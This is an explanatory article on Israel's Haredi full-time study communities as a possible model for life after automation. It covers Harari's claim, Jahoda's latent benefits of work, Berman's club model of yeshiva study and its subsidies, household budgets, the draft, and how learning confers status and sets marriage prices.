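# Full-time study communities as evidence about human life after automated labor

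## What are full-time study communities, and why are they compared with a world without jobs?

A full-time study community is a group in which many adults study as their main occupation and live on support from relatives, donors, an endowment or the state. The study is usually religious. The largest living example is the Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jewish community of Israel, which had about 1.45 million members in 2025, a seventh of the country's population. Its men study the Talmud, the record of ancient rabbinic law and argument. Unmarried students attend a yeshiva, and after marrying, many move to a kollel, a similar institution for married men that pays them a stipend. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, counted 169,366 students in yeshivas and kollels in 2023, 83 percent more than a decade before.

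Other societies have supported scholars in a similar way. Traditional Tibet recruited very large numbers of boys and kept them for life as celibate monks, a system that the anthropologist Melvyn Goldstein named mass monasticism. At Oxford and Cambridge, college endowments paid fellows who for centuries had to stay unmarried and often had few duties. Korea's Confucian academies, private foundations that spread from the sixteenth century, gave gentry men a place to study the classics and honour earlier scholars. The academies drew income from land that was often tax-free.

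An ordinary university differs from all of these because its students expect to leave and earn a living. A kollel member may stay for decades, and his community regards the studying itself as his contribution.

### A day in a kollel

The man studies in fixed sessions, as he did when he was a yeshiva student. Talmudic University's *Daily Schedule*, for one yeshiva in Florida, lists morning prayer at 6:30, Talmud from 8:00 to 12:30, a second session from 2:00 to 6:00, and study in pairs from 7:30 to 10:00 at night, with meals and prayers in between. The study sessions add up to eleven hours a day from Sunday to Thursday, with four more hours on Friday morning. Many married men cut the evening short to go home to their families, but the two daytime sessions alone total more than 42 hours over five days.

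Most of the work happens in pairs, with two men sitting across a table from each other with the same page open. One reads a few lines aloud and explains them, and the other looks for flaws in the explanation. They then check the medieval commentaries to see whether someone has already answered the objection. A pair can spend days on one page. The rabbi who heads the kollel chooses the subject and lectures on it, and in many places he also has to raise the money.

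Israel has written much the same working week into law through the Ministry of Education's funding criteria, *מבחנים לחלוקת כספים לצורך תמיכה של משרד החינוך במוסדות תורניים*. Under the version in force in March 2021, a man who had deferred his military service had to study at least 40 hours a week in a full-day kollel and could have no other occupation. A man who had served or was exempt had to study 35 hours and could earn money outside those hours. The ministry also recognised half-day kollels, with four consecutive hours of study a day on at least five days a week. It allowed twenty days of holiday in autumn, a month in spring and another break in late summer.

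The ministry pays the institution, which counts the men's stipends among its costs. Each full-day kollel student earns the institution 1.8 points, a half-day student 0.9 and an unmarried yeshiva student 1. The ministry sets the value of a point by dividing its budget by all the points claimed, so unless the budget grows, each new student slightly reduces what the state pays for the others.

Study on this scale is recent. The first modern kollel opened in Kovno, Lithuania, in 1877 with ten students, who lived apart from their families except on the Sabbath and could stay for at most four years. In Israel, only a few hundred men once followed yeshiva with a full programme of kollel study. The 2006 study *Between Torah Learning and Wage Earning* attributes the growth since then to financial support for students' families and to draft deferment, which lets students put off or avoid military service.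 Its main evidence comes from Stamford Hill, a largely Hasidic district of London, where young men face no draft. Only about a fifth of married Haredi men there studied full-time, and roughly two-thirds earned a living in some way. Each man chose how many years to spend in kollel, typically one to three among Hasidic men and three to five or more among the others, and then looked for work. These proportions are rough because they come mostly from interviews and chance conversations, but the gap between London and Israel is wide enough to suggest that lifelong study depends largely on Israeli policy and not on Haredi belief alone.

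### From the kollel to the jobless future

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought these scholars into the debate about automation. In a *Guardian* essay, *The meaning of life in a world without work*, Harari (2017) warned that most of today's jobs might disappear within decades and asked what people without them would do all day. His main answer was that they would play computer games. He argued that people have always found meaning in games they invented, that religion is one of these games, and that Haredi men already find contentment in it without paid work.

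Harari put the claim more strongly a year later in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, in a passage that Rosen quotes at length in *Yuval Harari and Religion*. He calls the Haredi way of life perhaps "the most successful experiment so far" in living contentedly in a world without jobs. He writes that about half of Haredi men never work, yet they report higher life satisfaction than any other section of Israeli society. He credits the strength of their community and the meaning they find in study and ritual. He suggests that people may come to see them as "the model for the future rather than a fossil from the past."

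It is too strong to say that Haredi men in full-time study never work. Cahaner and Malach put employment among Haredi men aged 25 to 66 at 54 percent in 2025, up from about a third in 2002. The other 46 percent had no job when counted, but some may have jobs at other points in their lives, since men leave the kollel at different ages. Harari's example is better read as describing a long stage of life that some men never leave.

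In The Jewish Chronicle's *What Charedim can teach us in a world of robots* (2018), Simon Eder, who directs a British Jewish educational group, asked whether Haredi devotion to study might be a model for an age of automation. He found that a few Talmudic rabbis wanted their sons to learn nothing but Torah, but the prevailing view favoured combining study with work, and the rabbis themselves had a variety of occupations. The closest precedent Eder could find for Harari's future was the messianic age as the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides imagined it, when there would be such plenty that people could devote themselves entirely to study. Maimonides also condemned scholars of his own day who lived on charity, but the two views are consistent because nobody would need charity in the messianic age.

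In 2020, Bloomberg Businessweek's *In a Post-Work World, Israel’s Ultra-Orthodox Point the Way* discussed the comparison alongside proposals for a universal basic income. The article described men who study religious texts for as much as 12 hours a day, and cited a government survey in which 98 percent of Haredim said they were satisfied with their lives. In the same article, Gilad Malach of the Israel Democracy Institute suspected that Haredim feel obliged to tell outsiders they are satisfied. Yossi Levi, an army major who grew up in the community, said he could not have studied all day and that Haredi society had offered him no choice.

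John Danaher, who writes on ethics and technology, had made a more philosophical objection in 2017. In a reply on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called the *Guardian* essay "a little flippant and shallow in its argumentation" and criticized two arguments he found in it.

The broader of the two arguments is that people already find great meaning in virtual games such as religion and consumerism, so a life spent in computer games could be meaningful too. Danaher answered that believers do not experience their religion as a game, because they think its rules are real and come from God. In his view, only an outsider sees points and levels, and seeing a religion that way takes away the value it had. People in a future of virtual games would know they were playing, so he concluded that the example of religion offers them no reassurance.

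The narrower argument is about what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called deep play, a game in which people invest so much that it becomes part of their real lives. Geertz's example was the Balinese cockfight, which people kept holding after the government banned it. Danaher found this argument more persuasive, and added that the friendships, skills and emotions that come from a game are real. But in every past case of deep play he could think of, the players also had jobs, families and other projects, so none of these cases shows what happens when games become the whole of life.

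Danaher's reply focused on games and did not address the scholars. One of his two objections has less force against them, because study fills most of a kollel member's waking day, while deep play does not fill a whole life. The other has more force, because the scholar does not think he is playing. If his contentment depends on believing that God commands the work, the kollel is good evidence about life under that belief but poor evidence about a life of pastimes.

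The loss of most paid work was a distant speculation when Harari wrote, but by late 2026 economists were estimating the timing and size of parts of it. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Most people would still have jobs in that case. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it.

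### What a job gives besides pay

Replacing lost income is the easier half of the problem, because a government can pay people who have no jobs. The harder half is replacing the other things a job provides, which the social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied for much of her career. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed and left most families without work. The villagers did less even though they had more free time. They borrowed fewer books from the library, although it had stopped charging for loans, and many of the men could not say afterwards how they had spent the day.

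Jahoda later distinguished the manifest benefit of a job, which is the pay, from five latent benefits that come with it whether or not the worker wants them:

- a structure for the day and week;
- regular contact with people outside the family;
- status, a recognised place in society;
- regular activity;
- a share in some purpose larger than one's own.

She granted that other institutions can supply some of these, but she thought that none in a modern society supplied all five and also gave people as strong a reason to turn up as the need to earn a living.

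The kollel may be the exception. Its scholars study in pairs during fixed daily sessions, and they believe that their study serves the whole Jewish people. Their status depends on neighbours who honour study more than earning money. Each scholar's reasons to turn up are a religious duty, a stipend and, in Israel, a draft deferment that he keeps only while he studies.

The villagers of Marienthal lost their wages and their occupation at the same time, so it is hard to say which loss did the damage. The kollel also helps with this problem, because kollel families are often poor too, but the men have a full day's occupation. Recipients of unconditional cash, meaning regular payments with no duty to work, have the money but must find the five latent benefits for themselves.

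### Four outcomes and three limits

A post-labor economy is one in which machines do nearly all the work people are now paid for. Study communities offer evidence on how such an economy would likely affect meaning, status, fertility and political stability. Haredi scholars say they are content, rank one another by learning, and raise large families. Their exemption from the army is one of the most bitter disputes in Israeli politics. Three features of these communities limit how far this evidence applies elsewhere.

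Members of full-time study communities are a selected group. A man who cannot bear a life of study may leave, and a survey of scholars will then miss him. Rosen, an Orthodox rabbi, raises this objection to Harari, arguing that many Orthodox Jews lack the mind or temperament for such a life. Israel's military draft has the opposite effect, keeping some men in yeshiva who would rather leave. Jewish Virtual Library cites a 2020 survey of Haredi men aged 18 to 30, in which between 20 and 33 percent would have left yeshiva for a job if the state had changed the age of exemption. A post-labor economy would include everyone, without either kind of selection.

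Kollel members also share a faith. Each believes that his study matters to God, and nearly everyone he meets agrees. Automation could fund similar stipends for other people, but it could not give them that conviction, which may explain much of the life satisfaction that Harari credits to study and community.

Working people, often including the scholar's wife, pay for his studies. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Early Childhood Daycare Subsidies in Israel in Different Sectors*, the mother works and the father studies in a kollel in 74 percent of the Haredi households eligible for a daycare subsidy. Taxpayers also pay part of the cost. The scholar therefore owes his study time partly to people he knows, who may admire or resent how he uses it. If machines supplied the income, he would not owe anyone for that time. He might no longer be resented, but he might also lose part of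 his reason to keep studying.

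## Why do Haredi fathers in poor families study instead of earning?

Many Haredi families are poor, and a second wage would help them. Cahaner and Malach (2025) report in *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society in Israel 2025*, the full Hebrew edition of their yearbook, that 33 percent of Haredi families were below the poverty line in 2023 after taxes and benefits, compared with 14 percent of other Jewish families. The gap was wider among children, at 45 percent compared with 13 percent. Before taxes and benefits, 52 percent of Haredi families were poor. According to Green (2026) in *Poverty Report 2024*, Israel's poorest city in 2024 was Modi'in Illit, where nearly all residents are Haredi.

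About 112,000 married Israeli men were studying in kollels in 2023. Someone has to pay for their study, and the men need a reason to accept what their families give up for it.

### Who pays for the study

The wife usually pays the largest share of the family's costs. In 2024, 81 percent of Haredi women aged 25 to 66 had paid work, compared with 82.5 percent of other Jewish women and 54 percent of Haredi men. In 2002, only half of Haredi women had jobs. Those who work now do so for about 32 hours a week, about six fewer than other Jewish women. More than two-fifths of them work in education, where the hours suit mothers and the job is often inside the community. In 2023 they earned an average of 9,441 shekels a month before deductions, two-thirds of what other Jewish women earned.

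Haredi girls also leave school better prepared for work than boys do. In 2022–23, 77 percent of final-year girls in Haredi schools took at least one matriculation exam, Israel's school-leaving test, compared with 15 percent of boys. Haredi women make up 42 percent of the women in Israel's government-supervised technological training, and most of them study software engineering. The army exempts them at 18, so they can start a job or a degree at an age when a man who leaves yeshiva risks being drafted.

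State money reaches the family as a stipend paid through the kollel and as child allowances paid directly to the parents. In the 1990s, families also received discounts on property taxes, health insurance premiums and school fees, according to the economist Eli Berman's *Subsidized Sacrifice* (1999). A student who is liable for the draft and has not settled his status with the military now loses his discount on social insurance contributions, under a court ruling described in the National Insurance Institute's *Implementation of the High Court decision* (2026).

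Parents pay for their married children's housing. Three-quarters of Haredi adults own their home, slightly more than among other Jews, although their income per person is about half as high. Berman explains that a marriage commonly depends on the parents providing an apartment, because a couple cannot afford rent while the husband is in yeshiva. Much of this money is borrowed. In the survey that Cahaner and Malach use, 41 percent of Haredim had a mortgage and 36 percent had other loans, compared with 29 and 28 percent of other Jews.

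Relatives and neighbours cover many of the shortfalls. Haredim who cannot meet their bills turn to family and to gemachs, charitable funds that lend money without interest, more than other Jews do. Only 41 percent of Haredim think they could manage an unexpected expense without their family's help, compared with 63 percent of other Jews.

### A sample budget

The table gives an illustrative monthly budget for a couple with three children and a father in full-time kollel. The mother earns the average wage of employed Haredi women. The family's spending matches the average cash spending of Haredi households in 2022, which had 5.1 people on average. The child allowance uses the National Insurance Institute's most recent rates, which are 169 shekels for the first child and 214 each for the second and third.

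| Item | Shekels a month |
|---|---|
| Mother's wage, before deductions | 9,441 |
| Child allowance (169 + 214 + 214) | 597 |
| Income before stipend and help | 10,038 |
| Cash spending | 12,353 |
| Gap | 2,315 |

A stipend, money from parents and loans have to fill the gap. The table leaves out the stipend because it varies by kollel. The true gap is larger than 2,315 shekels because the mother pays some tax and insurance and prices have risen since 2022. It also widens with each birth. The average Haredi household spends about 555 shekels per person on food alone, and the allowance for a fifth child covers less than a third of that.

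The mother's wage pays for about three-quarters of this family's spending. Wives contributed a much smaller share in 1995. Berman found that families with a father in yeshiva then had an average of 4.5 children at home and lived on about $1,150 a month, 42 percent of the income of the average two-parent Israeli family. Only 18 percent of that was earned, nearly all of it by the wife. Stipends and other payments from institutions made up 39 percent and child allowances 32 percent. Berman's average includes families in which the mother had no job, whereas the mother in the sample budget works. Still, women's employment has risen so much since 1995 that working wives probably now cover much of what the state used to pay.

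Cahaner and Malach found that Haredi households, including those with working fathers, had a gross income of 14,816 shekels a month in 2022, compared with 24,466 for other Jewish households. Work provided 69 percent of the Haredi income, and benefits and support provided 25 percent. After tax and an adjustment for family size that assumes each additional member adds less to expenses, Haredim had 4,027 shekels per person and other Jews had 8,307.

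These households may take in more money than they spend. In 2022 the average Haredi household received 13,347 shekels a month after tax and spent 12,353 in cash, which left almost 1,000. The Israel Democracy Institute reported a monthly deficit of 400 shekels for the same year, but it calculated this by subtracting gross income from total consumption of 15,190 shekels. Total consumption is probably higher than cash spending because it includes the rental value of homes that families own and live in, for which they pay no rent.

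Unreported earnings could make Haredi families look poorer than they are. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs compared surveys with tax records and found that Haredi households earned about 500 shekels a month more than they had reported in the surveys, according to Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*. Other Jewish households earned about 2,000 shekels more than they had reported, so the correction widens the gap between the two groups. But tax records do not capture cash work, and some kollel men have a strong reason to hide a job.

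Families also get by on less. Haredi households spend 1,494 shekels a month on transport and communications, compared with 3,424 for other Jewish households, because Haredim rely on buses and use the internet and smartphones less. They buy many goods cheaply through shops that serve the community. In 2024, a quarter of Haredi households lacked secure access to enough good food, compared with 19 percent of other Jewish households, a much smaller gap than in poverty rates.

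The average employed Haredi man earned 10,579 shekels a month in 2023, so a family in which both parents earned average wages would still have more than twice the earnings of the family in the table. Men now in kollel might earn less, since those with the best prospects may already have left.

### How many men study

The number of students matters to any explanation of why they study, and the published totals are easy to misread. The 2023 total of 169,366 is larger than the sum of the columns in Cahaner and Malach's own chart, 157,881, because the chart leaves out 11,485 students from abroad. Their Hebrew edition counts those students separately from the 111,604 Israeli men in kollels and the 46,277 unmarried Israelis in yeshivas.

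The rise of 83 percent in a decade is correct but misleading, because the Israel Democracy Institute measured it from 2013, an unusually low year, when the count was 92,489. The state had roughly halved its support for students who had not served in the army, and most overseas students had dropped off the register. From 2012, when the count was 112,103, the increase is 51 percent. Among Israelis alone it is 55 percent over eleven years, or about 4 percent a year. The Haredi population grows at about the same rate, so the share of Haredi men who study full-time has probably changed little since 2012.

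Some men also combine study with work. About 106,000 Haredi men of working age had jobs in 2024, and their employment rate was 54 percent, which implies about 196,000 men in that age group. Workers and kollel students together number more than that, because some students are younger than 25 or older than 66 and others hold part-time jobs, as the rules for half-day kollels allow.

### The puzzle of the exempt student

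The obvious explanation for full-time study in Israel is that it deferred the draft. In the 1990s, the deferment became a permanent exemption at 41, or at 35 for a father of five. A man who took even a part-time job before then could be drafted.

The draft is probably not the main reason, because many men keep studying after they become exempt. Berman's central question in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (1998) is why fathers with families in poverty do this. The share of Haredi men aged 25 to 54 who did not work because they were in full-time yeshiva rose from 41 percent in 1980 to 60 percent in 1996, and on average they stayed until about 40. Berman found no sharp drop in attendance at 35 or at 41. Among men aged 41 to 45, all of them exempt for life, 46 percent were still in yeshiva.

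A man studying full-time at 35 could earn more than twice his stipend by taking a job, and by 45, with ten years' experience, about two and a half times the stipend. His family needed the money most around that age, when the oldest children were marrying and each new couple needed an apartment.

Haredi men outside Israel were less likely to study full-time, even when they followed the same rabbis. In Montreal's Hasidic community, only 6 percent of men aged 25 or older studied full-time, when the figure for Haredi men in Israel aged 25 to 54 was 60 percent. Berman concluded that men outside Israel rarely stayed in yeshiva past 25.

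By 2023 the age of exemption from military service had fallen to 26, and 81 percent of Israeli kollel men were already exempt. More than half of the men were over 31. Cahaner and Malach infer that kollel is more than an alternative to the army and that religious, cultural and social motives keep men there.

The stopping age of 25 for men outside Israel is less reliable. Even in London, where most men go on to work, a few years of kollel after the wedding would take many of them past 25. In Lakewood, New Jersey, married students at Beth Medrash Govoha, one of the largest yeshivas in the world, commonly stay for some years after the wedding. Twenty-five is therefore too early for Lakewood, although most of its men do go on to earn a living. Men abroad still study for far less time after marriage than men in Israel, some years compared with several decades.

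### How a club keeps out free riders

Berman's answer builds on a model by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who treated a strict religious group as a club. Its members produce what economists call a club good, something valuable that they provide to one another and outsiders cannot have.

In a Haredi community the club good is mutual aid. Members lend without interest, visit the sick, find matches for the unmarried and help each other look for work. In 2023–24, 43 percent of Haredi adults volunteered and 87 percent donated money, compared with 29 and 61 percent of other Jews. Berman describes this aid as insurance of the kind people usually offer only to close family.

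The first problem for such a club is that every hour a member spends earning and consuming outside is an hour he does not spend helping others. The club can respond by making the outside world less attractive. A man who keeps strict dietary laws cannot eat in most restaurants or at most colleagues' homes, so a higher wage is worth less to him. In Iannaccone's account, religious prohibitions work like a tax on life outside the community. Berman uses the same idea to explain why Haredi practice became stricter in the nineteenth century, just as Jews in Europe became able to earn good wages among their neighbours.

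The other problem is free riders, who would take the club's help and give little back, or leave once they had received it. It cannot observe commitment directly, but it can require a sacrifice that only committed people are willing to make. Economists call this a costly signal. Years in yeshiva work as one because they are much harder for a man who wants a good salary and a secular life than for one who loves study and cares little for money. Haredi parents looking for a son-in-law have a particular interest in telling the two apart, because a secret doubter could draw their daughter and grandchildren away from the faith.

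If the state pays a benefit only to members of the community, membership becomes worth more and attracts more free riders, and the old amount of study no longer keeps them out. The community comes to expect a longer period of study, and the extra years offset part of the benefit. Draft deferment has a similar effect, because as long as study protects a man from the army, other people cannot tell whether he is devout or merely avoiding service. In Berman's view, this is why a few years of study are enough in New York, while an Israeli has to keep studying long after the army would no longer draft him.

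### A worked example

A simplified version of the model needs only one formula. Let *B* be the value of membership over a lifetime, *s* any subsidy that only members receive, and *c* the cost of each year of study to an outsider who wants the benefits without the commitment. He stays away if the study costs him at least as much as he would gain. The shortest requirement that keeps him out is therefore

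*t* = (*B* + *s*) / *c* years.

A committed member faces the same requirement, but his yearly cost, *m*, is lower. His net gain is *B* + *s* − *m* × *t*.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Let *B* be 200,000 shekels, *c* 50,000 and *m* 30,000. Without a subsidy the club asks for 200,000 / 50,000 = 4 years. Those years cost the member 120,000, which leaves a gain of 80,000. The state then gives every member 100,000.

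| | Years required | Member's cost | Member's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| 100,000 to members only | 6 | 180,000 | 120,000 |
| 100,000 to everyone | 4 | 120,000 | 180,000 |

The subsidy to members raises the requirement to six years. Each member ends up only 40,000 better off, because 60 percent of the money has gone into longer study. The share lost is always *m* / *c*, here 30,000 / 50,000, so it grows as the cost of study for committed members gets closer to the cost for free riders. Berman's view is close to the extreme in which the whole subsidy is lost. He argues that drafting Haredim on the same terms as everyone else would leave the community almost as well off.

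A stipend for each year of study leads to the same loss. If the state pays 10,000 a year to anyone in yeshiva, the outsider's yearly cost falls to 40,000 and the member's to 20,000. The requirement then rises to five years. The state spends 50,000 on each member, whose net gain rises by only 20,000, to 100,000.

If the state pays the same 100,000 to members and non-members, joining becomes no more attractive. The requirement stays at four years, and the member keeps the whole payment. Berman therefore proposes replacing stipends and draft exemptions with job training for anyone out of work, and with income support or child allowances that depend on need or on the number of children.

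In this model, a year of study is a sacrifice mainly because the man gives up income. If machines did most paid work, a free rider would lose little by studying in a kollel, so a community that wanted to test commitment would need a longer period of study or a different test.

Yoram Weiss, an economist who commented on Berman's paper, objected that a community knows a man thoroughly by the time he is 40, so he should have little left to prove. Berman replied with the answer an older student typically gives when asked whether he could still stray, "Of course, I haven't been tested till I leave." He added that a father of that age is about to ask the community for help buying apartments for his children, which makes its trust especially valuable to him. The reply is reasonable, but it makes study a signal that a man must keep renewing, whereas the formula treats it as a one-time entry fee.

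Rosenberg (2001), in *Club Theory and The Ultra-Orthodox Jewish Community*, also treats the community as a club, but argues more broadly that some of Berman's assumptions do not fit how its members behave. Changing those assumptions gives another reason for the long years of study and leads to different policies for bringing students into the army.

### Devotion, the draft and schooling

Many Haredim would say that the men study because God commands it and because they love it. Devotion is surely part of the explanation, since study would have no value as a signal without it. But devotion does not explain why full-time study is more common in some places and periods than in others. The followers of one rabbi are presumably no less devout in Montreal than in Jerusalem. According to a 2001 essay in the Israeli journal Azure, the great yeshivas of nineteenth-century Eastern Europe trained a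 small elite, supported by working men who studied in their spare time. Most Orthodox men of that period could not put off work for even a few years.

A stronger rival to Berman's model combines devotion and subsidy. On this view, Haredi men everywhere value study, and Israelis do more of it because the state makes it cheap, so study need not signal commitment. Berman's answer to one version of this is that communities abroad are richer, so if long study were simply a luxury, men in New York would study longer. That rules out income as the explanation but not price, because a year of study costs an American more. Berman's model predicts that benefits unrelated to study, such as cheaper housing for Haredim, should also lengthen it, while the price account predicts that they should matter little. Israeli evidence does not separate the two accounts cleanly, because political power brought the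 community stipends, school funding and other benefits at about the same time.

The draft explains more than the figures on exempt men suggest, because it can shape a man's life long after it stops applying to him. At 18 he chooses between yeshiva and the army, and until he is exempt the draft penalizes any attempt at paid work. By the time he is exempt, he may have several children and no work experience. In the 1990s a man over 30 also had to have studied without a break to qualify for a stipend or a deferment, so he could not try a job and then return to study. Berman called this an enormous tax on the first hour of work.

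Lack of secular schooling also lowers what Haredi men can earn later. Only 6 percent of Haredi boys earn a matriculation certificate, compared with 86 percent of pupils in the other Jewish state schools. In the early 1990s, each additional year of secular education raised an Israeli's wage by 9.4 percent, while each year of yeshiva raised it by 1.8 percent. Employed Haredi men now earn 49 percent of what other Jewish men earn, down from 71 percent in 2003, as the rest of the workforce has become more skilled.

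Poor schooling lowers the wage a man could earn, so he gives up less by studying. It cannot be the whole cause, since even in the 1990s a man could double his stipend by working, and Hasidic men in Montreal found jobs without much secular education. State schools for Haredim, which teach a core secular curriculum, will provide a better test. They had 1,200 boys in 2014 and 11,900 in 2024, about 8 percent of all Haredi boys, according to the study that Ynetnews described. If poor schooling keeps men from working, these boys should work at much higher rates in their late twenties than other Haredi men. But their parents chose the schools against the advice of prominent rabbis, so the boys may differ from other Haredi boys in more than their education.

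### What happened when the incentives changed

Full-time study has grown and stalled with government policy over several decades. According to Prospect's *An Orthodox challenge*, about a fifth of Haredi men aged 35 to 54 had no job in the late 1970s, and by 2008 two-thirds had none. Among all prime-aged Israeli men, the share working or looking for work fell from 94 percent in 1970 to 86 percent in 1993, then the lowest rate in the developed world. In *Human Capital Investment and Nonparticipation*, Berman and Klinov counted full-time yeshiva study among the causes and noted that no other country had it.

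Berman's best evidence on subsidies comes from comparing two groups of Haredim. In 1984 Haredim whose families came from Arab countries, known in Israel as Sephardim, founded their own party, Shas. Their schools, yeshivas and charities had received much less state money than those of the Ashkenazim, the Jews of European origin, and Shas quickly won large increases for them. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s the share of Sephardi Haredi men aged 25 to 54 in full-time yeshiva rose 16 percentage points, from 38 to 54 percent. Among Ashkenazi Haredi men, whose funding had grown less, it rose less than 8 points.

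The comparison is persuasive because both groups lived under the same draft law and general welfare rules. But it may not isolate the effect of the subsidy, because Shas brought a religious revival along with the money and opened yeshivas where there had been few. Berman also credits the money with a rise in Sephardi birth rates.

Cuts in child allowances offer a test of whether reducing state support leads more Haredi men to work. Around 2000 the state paid 642 shekels a month for a sixth child. After the reforms of the early 2000s it paid 120 for a sixth child born under the new rules. Haredi men's employment rose from a low of 35 percent in 2002 to 37 percent in 2003 and 45 percent in 2013. Employment among other Jewish men rose almost as much between 2003 and 2013, from 78 to 85 percent. This suggests that the cuts explain little of the Haredi increase, although Haredi employment started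 from a far lower base.

In 2013 and 2014, while the Haredi parties were out of government, the state halved its support for students who had not served in the army and exempted students aged 22 to 28 from service. Between 2012 and 2014 the number of registered students fell by 16,000, the only fall in a quarter of a century. Overseas students accounted for more than half of the fall, and most of them were back on the register by 2016. They may have kept studying throughout. The count depends on which students the state will fund, so it can fall even if no one stops studying.

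About 6,200 married Israeli men left the register, 9 percent of the total. The number of students with a permanent exemption hardly changed, even though thousands of men had just become eligible for one. Most likely, some of the newly exempt men left for work, and older students stayed despite the loss of money. Haredi men's employment rate rose from 45 percent in 2013 to 52 percent in 2015, partly because the statistics office changed how it identifies Haredim. After the Haredi parties returned to government in 2015, the register grew again and the employment rate stopped rising for years.

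Haredi men have recently faced both the threat of the draft and the loss of money. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army sent draft notices to Haredi men who had jobs or were in higher education, some of whom it found through payroll records. Employment among Haredi men fell from 55 to 54 percent in 2024. Eitan Regev of the Haredi Institute for Public Affairs blamed the notices, which in his view pushed some men back into yeshiva and others into undeclared work. The war economy could also explain a drop of that size.

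In 2024 the High Court ruled that the Ministry of Education could not fund students who were liable for the draft. The number of funded students fell from 169,366 to 109,182, and almost all Israeli yeshiva students of draft age were no longer funded. The number of married students over 31, whom the ruling did not affect, rose by 5 percent. The cut has not so far raised employment among Haredi men, which was 53.3 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, lower than before the ruling. A 24-year-old student who loses his stipend still faces the draft if he leaves his yeshiva, and a job would make him easier for the army to find.

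## How do people gain standing in a community where earning does not give it?

A Haredi man who earns well may have less standing among his neighbours than a man who lives on a stipend and his wife's wage, because the neighbours rank men mainly by their learning. This ranking is strictest among the Lithuanians, the non-Hasidic Ashkenazim who model their yeshivas on those of nineteenth-century Lithuania. Hasidic groups, each led by a hereditary rebbe, and Sephardi Haredim also honour learning, but they think better of men with jobs than the Lithuanians do.

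### How the study hall ranks men

A Lithuanian Haredi boy's standing begins to form at about 17, when he applies to a higher yeshiva. Israel had 433 higher yeshivas in 2021–22, with 47,749 students, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *From the Yeshiva World to the Practical World*. A few, such as Hebron and Mir in Jerusalem and Ponevezh in Bnei Brak, can choose among the best applicants, and a place at one of them raises a student's reputation for years.

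Students in a yeshiva judge one another every day. A man cannot bluff for long with a partner who questions each line he explains, and the whole room hears when someone raises a good objection during a lecture. Students call the most gifted an *ilui*, a prodigy. Parents considering a student for their daughter usually ask his teachers and study partners about him, so these opinions also reach people outside the yeshiva.

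Outstanding students can later expect desirable jobs in religious institutions. But yeshiva lecturing posts are scarce, so most men benefit from their rank mainly in marriage.

### What rank is worth in marriage

Haredi men married at about 23 on average in 2023, and women at about 22. A matchmaker proposes a couple, and the two families make enquiries and negotiate. By custom, the parents pay for the wedding and the furniture (Al-Monitor, 2016), and they also help with an apartment. In Lithuanian families, the bride's parents pay more if the groom is a better student.

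In the mid-2000s a Haredi newspaper, *Bakehillah*, published a price list for grooms. According to My Jewish Learning's *The Cost of Torah*, a bride's parents had to pay for everything if the groom was a prodigy from Hebron or a similar yeshiva. According to Ynetnews' *How much would you pay for a groom?*, a prodigy at a yeshiva just below that level asked for two-thirds of an apartment, and an average student there asked for half. Students at ordinary yeshivas also asked for half. These are asking prices that journalists collected from interviews and the Haredi press, so families may have settled for less.

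Al-Monitor put the average number of children at seven. At that average, parents who contribute half an apartment to each child's marriage pay for three and a half apartments.

The payments work somewhat like an auction. Only a few students can be the best of their year, so when every family offers more, the price rises without producing more prodigies. "It's a market thing, supply and demand," one student at a prestigious Jerusalem yeshiva told Ynetnews. A passage quoted on the blog Wolfish Musings (2007) describes yeshiva heads who pressed grooms to take a full apartment because the payment was evidence of the yeshiva's prestige, even when the grooms wanted to spare their parents. A groom who accepted less might also have to take a job to pay for his home.

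Other yeshiva heads worried that debt was endangering parents' health, and encouraged couples to buy homes together in cheaper towns. The leader of the Gur Hasidim went further and limited what parents could give a couple, according to Ynetnews' *The business of Haredi weddings*. A rebbe can impose such a limit on all his followers, but Lithuanian families have no single leader, and a family that gives less on its own risks losing the groom.

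Prices also fall when families have less money. Israel Hayom (2020) reported that the pandemic had lowered them by hundreds of thousands of shekels. Couples now pay more of the cost themselves. According to the Haredi journal Tzarich Iyun, a Lithuanian kollel student with a mortgage of 100,000 shekels was exceptional fifteen years earlier, but young couples are now expected to borrow.

Earning still brings standing indirectly. A businessman can use his income to marry his daughter to a distinguished scholar and share in the scholar's prestige, even though his neighbours would not honour him for the income itself.

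### Who loses

Men who are poor at study, or dislike it, lose out most directly. Researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute surveyed 530 yeshiva students and interviewed 15 Haredi educators and rabbis. They concluded that students who cannot devote themselves fully to study are forced to stay in yeshiva because their community regards no other path as legitimate. About 8,300 students, more than one in six, attend what the researchers call "soft yeshivas," which have lighter study and offer classes and social activities that the mainstream would not accept.

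Men who work also lose standing. Ynetnews' *A match made in heaven* reports that matchmakers consider a man who chooses a job over yeshiva "second rate". Accounts differ on how much else he loses. Cross-Currents' *Has Work Become Kosher in the Israeli Yeshiva World?*, by an American Orthodox rabbi, describes Lithuanian neighbourhoods that did not welcome working men and schools that refused their children. Several readers who had lived in Israel called this a caricature. One, who had spent more than five years in strongly Lithuanian parts of Jerusalem, remembered working men who were prominent in the community and whose children attended mainstream schools. Another thought the real test was whether a man kept Torah at the centre of his life after he took a job. More than half of Haredi men now have jobs, which makes general shunning unlikely, but many of them are Hasidic or Sephardi, so the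 figure does not show how Lithuanian communities treat working men.

Women have little chance to gain rank through their own learning, since Haredi girls' schools do not teach Talmud. A woman's standing depends on her husband and her family. Matchmakers rate her lower if her parents are divorced, and her good character does not make up for it. Her job matters largely because it allows her husband to study. In a Ynetnews opinion column, a writer reported hearing that many young women would personally prefer a husband who earned a living but did not expect to marry one, because a man in their community who wanted something other than study would not be of the quality they were looking for.

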